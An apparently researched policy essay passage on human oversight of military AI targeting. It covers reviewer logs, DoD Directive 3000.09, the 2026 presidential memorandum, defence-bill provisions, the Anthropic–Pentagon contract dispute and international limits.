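Viewing times can mislead. A file can stay open for 40 minutes while the reviewer is at lunch, and an expert may need only two minutes to recognise a playground. A very short time is better evidence that a reviewer didn't read the file, since nobody can read ten documents in 20 seconds. If reviewers know that managers track viewing times, some will leave files open to look diligent.

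Logs can also make a crumple zone worse. Software easily records every click an analyst makes, but it doesn't record a manager demanding more targets in a meeting. The border agency's log has the engineer's score, the page and the official's signature, but not the reason for setting the threshold at 80 or the decision to leave out employment records. An investigator who had only that log would probably blame the official. The people who set thresholds, staffing levels and daily targets should therefore have to sign and date those decisions too.

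The agency under investigation also shouldn't hold the only copy of the approval record. Turse reports that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre scrapped a database of civilian harm records as it lost its staff. An inspector general or a court could hold a sealed copy of each approval record, which the agency couldn't alter or delete, and open it only after a serious complaint. This would keep the agency's methods secret from smugglers but let a judge see what the official saw before signing the engineer's removal.

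## Who sets the limits on use

A sealed record could show a judge that an officer looked at a target for 20 seconds before approving it, but the judge would still need a standard for how long the officer should have looked. In the United States, the president and the Pentagon mainly set that standard, rather than the officers themselves, and Congress can overrule them by passing a law. Governments can also agree on common limits, and the companies that supply AI models can refuse to allow some uses.

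### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ..."

The directive requires a weapon's design to let people exercise judgment, but they don't have to approve each shot. It doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that the word was deliberately flexible and that judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and then let the weapon find its own targets.

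The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Because it permits such weapons, it can't also require a person in the loop for every target. Yet a Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The official may have meant only that a person switches the weapon on. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-recognition experiments and ran the Pentagon office behind the 2023 revision, described the directive more exactly when he told reporters at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (quoted in Breaking Defense).

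Its other demands are more concrete. The military must test weapons in realistic conditions, against opponents trying to defeat them. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions off. The new shift on the USS Gettysburg lacked this kind of status information and didn't know that its identification equipment was faulty.

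Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials both before formal development and before entering service. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree to development. For entry into service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The reviewers check the test results, the training, the legal review and the risk to anyone who isn't a target. If developers later make substantial changes to the algorithms or the intended targets, the weapon needs a new review. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the review, but not the basic requirement about human judgment.

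The examples below show which systems need the review.

| System | How the directive treats it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A missile sent to a building that an officer chose | Semi-autonomous at most | No |
| A drone sent after one particular column of tanks | Semi-autonomous, because the operator chose a specific group | No |
| The same drone, told to attack any tank of that model in a valley | Autonomous, because a model of tank isn't a specific group | Yes |
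| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles unless the crew stops it | Operator-supervised defence against objects | No |
| A gun that fires by itself at people approaching a base | Autonomous, and its targets are people | Yes |
| A program that attacks enemy computers by itself | Outside the directive | No |
| Software that ranks buildings for officers to bomb | Outside the directive, unless it is part of a weapon system | No |

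The last row matters most for outputs that people act on. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which could exempt software such as Maven because it only proposes targets for people to approve and has no warhead. A lawyer could argue that Maven is part of the weapons it helps to aim. It would then have to meet the rules on testing and controls, but it would probably still count as semi-autonomous. That category includes systems that identify possible targets and draw an operator's attention to them, provided that the operator makes the selection. The directive doesn't set a minimum time for the selection, so the arrangement would still be semi-autonomous if an officer accepted 300 recommendations in a shift.

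*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. This would close the gap, but a broad definition could also cover the weather forecasts and translation tools that inform air strikes, and three senior officials can't review them all. It would be more practical to cover only software that names particular people or places as targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also argues for updating the definitions, but not for replacing them.

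It is hard to tell how strictly the Pentagon applies its existing rules. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it has used the review process, or for which weapons.

### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that.

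The memorandum gives little detail on what the new version should require. The new version must ensure that the military adopts AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities", and must fit a general policy of adopting AI faster, adapting commercial products, making them reliable and holding commanders and agency heads accountable. The memorandum criticises other countries for using AI with little regard for "appropriate human oversight", but none of its own clauses requires a person to approve anything. It does require AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop would meet this requirement.

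The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the revision and kept it private. A law passed in 2023 requires the secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some lawmakers could know about changes that the public has not seen. The 2023 text is still the latest public version.

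Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what was going into the update, and told NOTUS that he feared the department would move too fast. Horowitz was less worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That is a fair point about weapons, but the missiles at Minab seem to have hit their intended target, and the failure was in the information used to choose it. A military can insist on reliable missiles and still give reviewers too little time to check the targets.

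#### What happened to the 2024 framework

The memorandum also ended the Biden administration's rules on AI in national security. It "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* identifies Memorandum-25 as Biden's memorandum of October 2024. The framework that restricted AI estimates of civilian casualties was guidance issued under Biden's memorandum, so it was almost certainly rescinded too.

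Several of its other bans were unusually specific. Agencies could not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status or entry to the country. They could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs without warning readers that it was. They also had to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

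The rule about warnings was apparently still in force in spring 2026, when the chatbot-assisted report about the Chinese ship reached commanders looking like any other. Perhaps the analyst had added enough other material that the report wasn't based "solely" on AI. Either way, the rule didn't ensure that commanders knew how the report had been made. Still, an inspector can easily check whether a report carries a warning. The memorandum's broader requirement that AI use be consistent with civil liberties is much harder to check, and the privacy group EPIC dismisses it as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

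The administration argues that earlier governments imposed "undue bureaucracy" and kept good technology from soldiers who needed it. It also meant the gap to be temporary. The memorandum ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems, again within 90 days, which should follow the civilian rules in M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". If officials take that instruction seriously, intelligence agencies could have to test systems and assess their impact much as civilian agencies do. But the same officials decide what is appropriate, and the memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the limits.

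### Human judgment in the defence bill

A president can remove a framework with one sentence, and a deputy secretary can waive a weapon's review. Congress can make a limit harder to remove by putting it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets Pentagon policy.

The Senate's version of the defense bill for fiscal 2027 would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals inside the United States, or to plan attacks without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS. The bill would also write some of Directive 3000.09's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen.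 Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

The restriction on planning attacks would be the biggest change for decision-support software. It uses the directive's phrase but applies it to planning, so it would cover a list of proposed targets as well as the weapon that hits them. The bill doesn't define the phrase either. A commander whose reviewers had 2.4 minutes per target could call that appropriate, and a court would have little basis for judging that claim.

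Congress has good reasons not to set a fixed review time. A crew facing a missile has seconds, while staff planning to bomb a building may have weeks. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI may be out of date within six months. But Congress could leave the amount of judgment open and still make the Pentagon write down, for each kind of strike, how long a check should take and which records a reviewer must open. If the Pentagon chose two hours for a building picked in advance, a commander with 20 reviewers couldn't order 1,000 such strikes in a day without breaking that rule. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) credit the Senate with taking steps to restrict military AI but find that important gaps remain in civilian protection.

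None of these provisions was law in early December. The Senate committee had reported its bill on 16 June and the House had passed its own on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text but did not list which AI provisions it kept. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers released versions that day and had not settled all their differences.

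Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September to bring the military's drone programmes under one headquarters. Formally creating it requires an act of Congress, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). But the officials in charge wrote that if Congress doesn't legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". If lawmakers wait for the finished command before writing rules for it, much of it may already exist by the time they act.

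### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The sharpest dispute of 2026 was over whether suppliers can also set limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons.

On 9 January 2026, the Pentagon issued three memoranda. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes them as setting an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. Under one of them, officials had 180 days to put language allowing "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic would not drop its two exceptions, and Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. When it still refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that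 he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage or spy on American systems.

The government's best argument is that democratic institutions should set the limits on military use. Voters choose the people who command the armed forces, and courts and legislators decide what those forces may do, but nobody elected Anthropic's board. If every supplier added its own conditions, an officer in the middle of an attack might have to work out whether a company's policy allowed the next step, and those policies could differ between suppliers. The Pentagon also maintained that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that it did not want to remove humans from decisions about force, so by its account the dispute was about who decides.

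Anthropic gave a different argument for each exception. On weapons, it argued that current models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets alone, and it offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. This is like an aircraft maker refusing to approve a plane for loads that might break its wings. The maker usually knows more about the product's weaknesses than the buyer does.

Anthropic argued that the law on surveillance had fallen behind. Government agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial brokers. One record reveals little, but agencies could use AI to combine millions of them into detailed accounts of people's lives without a warrant. A promise to stay within the law wouldn't prevent that. Anthropic has less special authority on this question, because a model's developer is no better placed than anyone else to judge what a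 free society should permit. But its point about the law is sound and applies more widely, since the executive writes many of the rules that determine what its own agencies may lawfully do, and can change them or keep them secret.

The democratic argument works well against a supplier that sells a system and then tries to direct its use, but it is weaker against one that announces its conditions beforehand and accepts losing the sale. A government can normally buy from somebody else. If only one company makes a model good enough for the job, its refusal does limit an elected government. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the government was treating Claude as both a security risk and essential to security. That objection is hard to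 answer. The Pentagon can protect its freedom to choose its tools by cancelling a contract, and branding the company a danger mostly punishes it for refusing.

Whether Anthropic or the Pentagon won the dispute would have changed little for the people who review outputs. Anthropic's exception covered weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. Both sides' terms allowed Claude to help draw up a list of 1,000 buildings that officers then approved in two minutes each.

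#### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline, accepting use for all lawful purposes. The published terms bar the Pentagon from using OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't generally require such control, so the clause may exclude very little.

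However, the terms cite the directive by its January 2023 date, and OpenAI said that the standards in force when it signed would continue to apply even if the government later changed its policies. The company also kept some practical control by running the models in the cloud, using its own safety software and involving staff with security clearances. In March, after public criticism, the two sides added an explicit ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. This ban is close to one of Anthropic's exceptions, although OpenAI accepted the principle that Anthropic had rejected.

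#### The courts and the new contract rule

Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government-wide ban and one version of the risk designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. The judges gave more weight to the military's need to choose its suppliers during a war than to one company's financial losses. Together, the rulings kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let other agencies keep using its models. Both rulings were temporary, and neither settled whether the designations were legal.

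The June memorandum then turned the dispute into a general policy. It tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its aims. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes this as a penalty for companies that repeatedly limit government use, and notes that it is widely seen as a response to Anthropic. The memorandum's wording is less direct. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency can grant exceptions for up to a year.

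A contract term that forbids surveillance doesn't disable anything, so a company could argue that it complies. Models trained to refuse certain requests are a harder case, as is safety software controlled by the supplier, which was part of what OpenAI relied on. The government has a strong reason for the rule, because a company that could switch off a model during a battle could get soldiers killed. But the supplier may be the first to discover a dangerous fault, perhaps from another customer, and under this policy it would need the government's agreement before withdrawing or changing the model. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by requiring suppliers to report serious faults at once and naming an official who must decide within hours whether to suspend the system.

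### Limits between governments

Most international limits leave out either national security or outputs that a person approves. The EU's AI Act, the clearest case, doesn't apply to AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs the system. EU countries have kept national security largely under their own control and were unwilling to give that up in a law about AI.

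The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the fictional border agency used its scoring model for ordinary immigration checks as well as national security, the Act would apply. But if an intelligence service ran the model on its own and sent the agency only the engineer's name, the service's use would fall outside the Act, including the Article 14 duties on oversight. The official at the border would then know even less about how the engineer came to be named. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply, but to rely on them, the engineer would first have to find out that the model existed.

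The United States and China have agreed on one narrow limit. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty, provides for no inspections, and covers only the decision itself. The American framework that the June memorandum ended went further by requiring a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president, which would plausibly have covered warnings and intelligence summaries. The Senate's proposed ban would put the narrower promise into US law, where a later president couldn't drop it alone.

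Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. A group of government experts had a mandate to draft the elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any one country can block a text. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that international forums had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons.

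The draft the experts were discussing covered weapons that can select and attack a target without human intervention. A country could therefore accept all of it and still let an officer approve 1,000 computer-generated targets a day. The experts' mandate was also only to work out elements, so even if the conference had agreed on everything, governments would still have had to negotiate and ratify a treaty.
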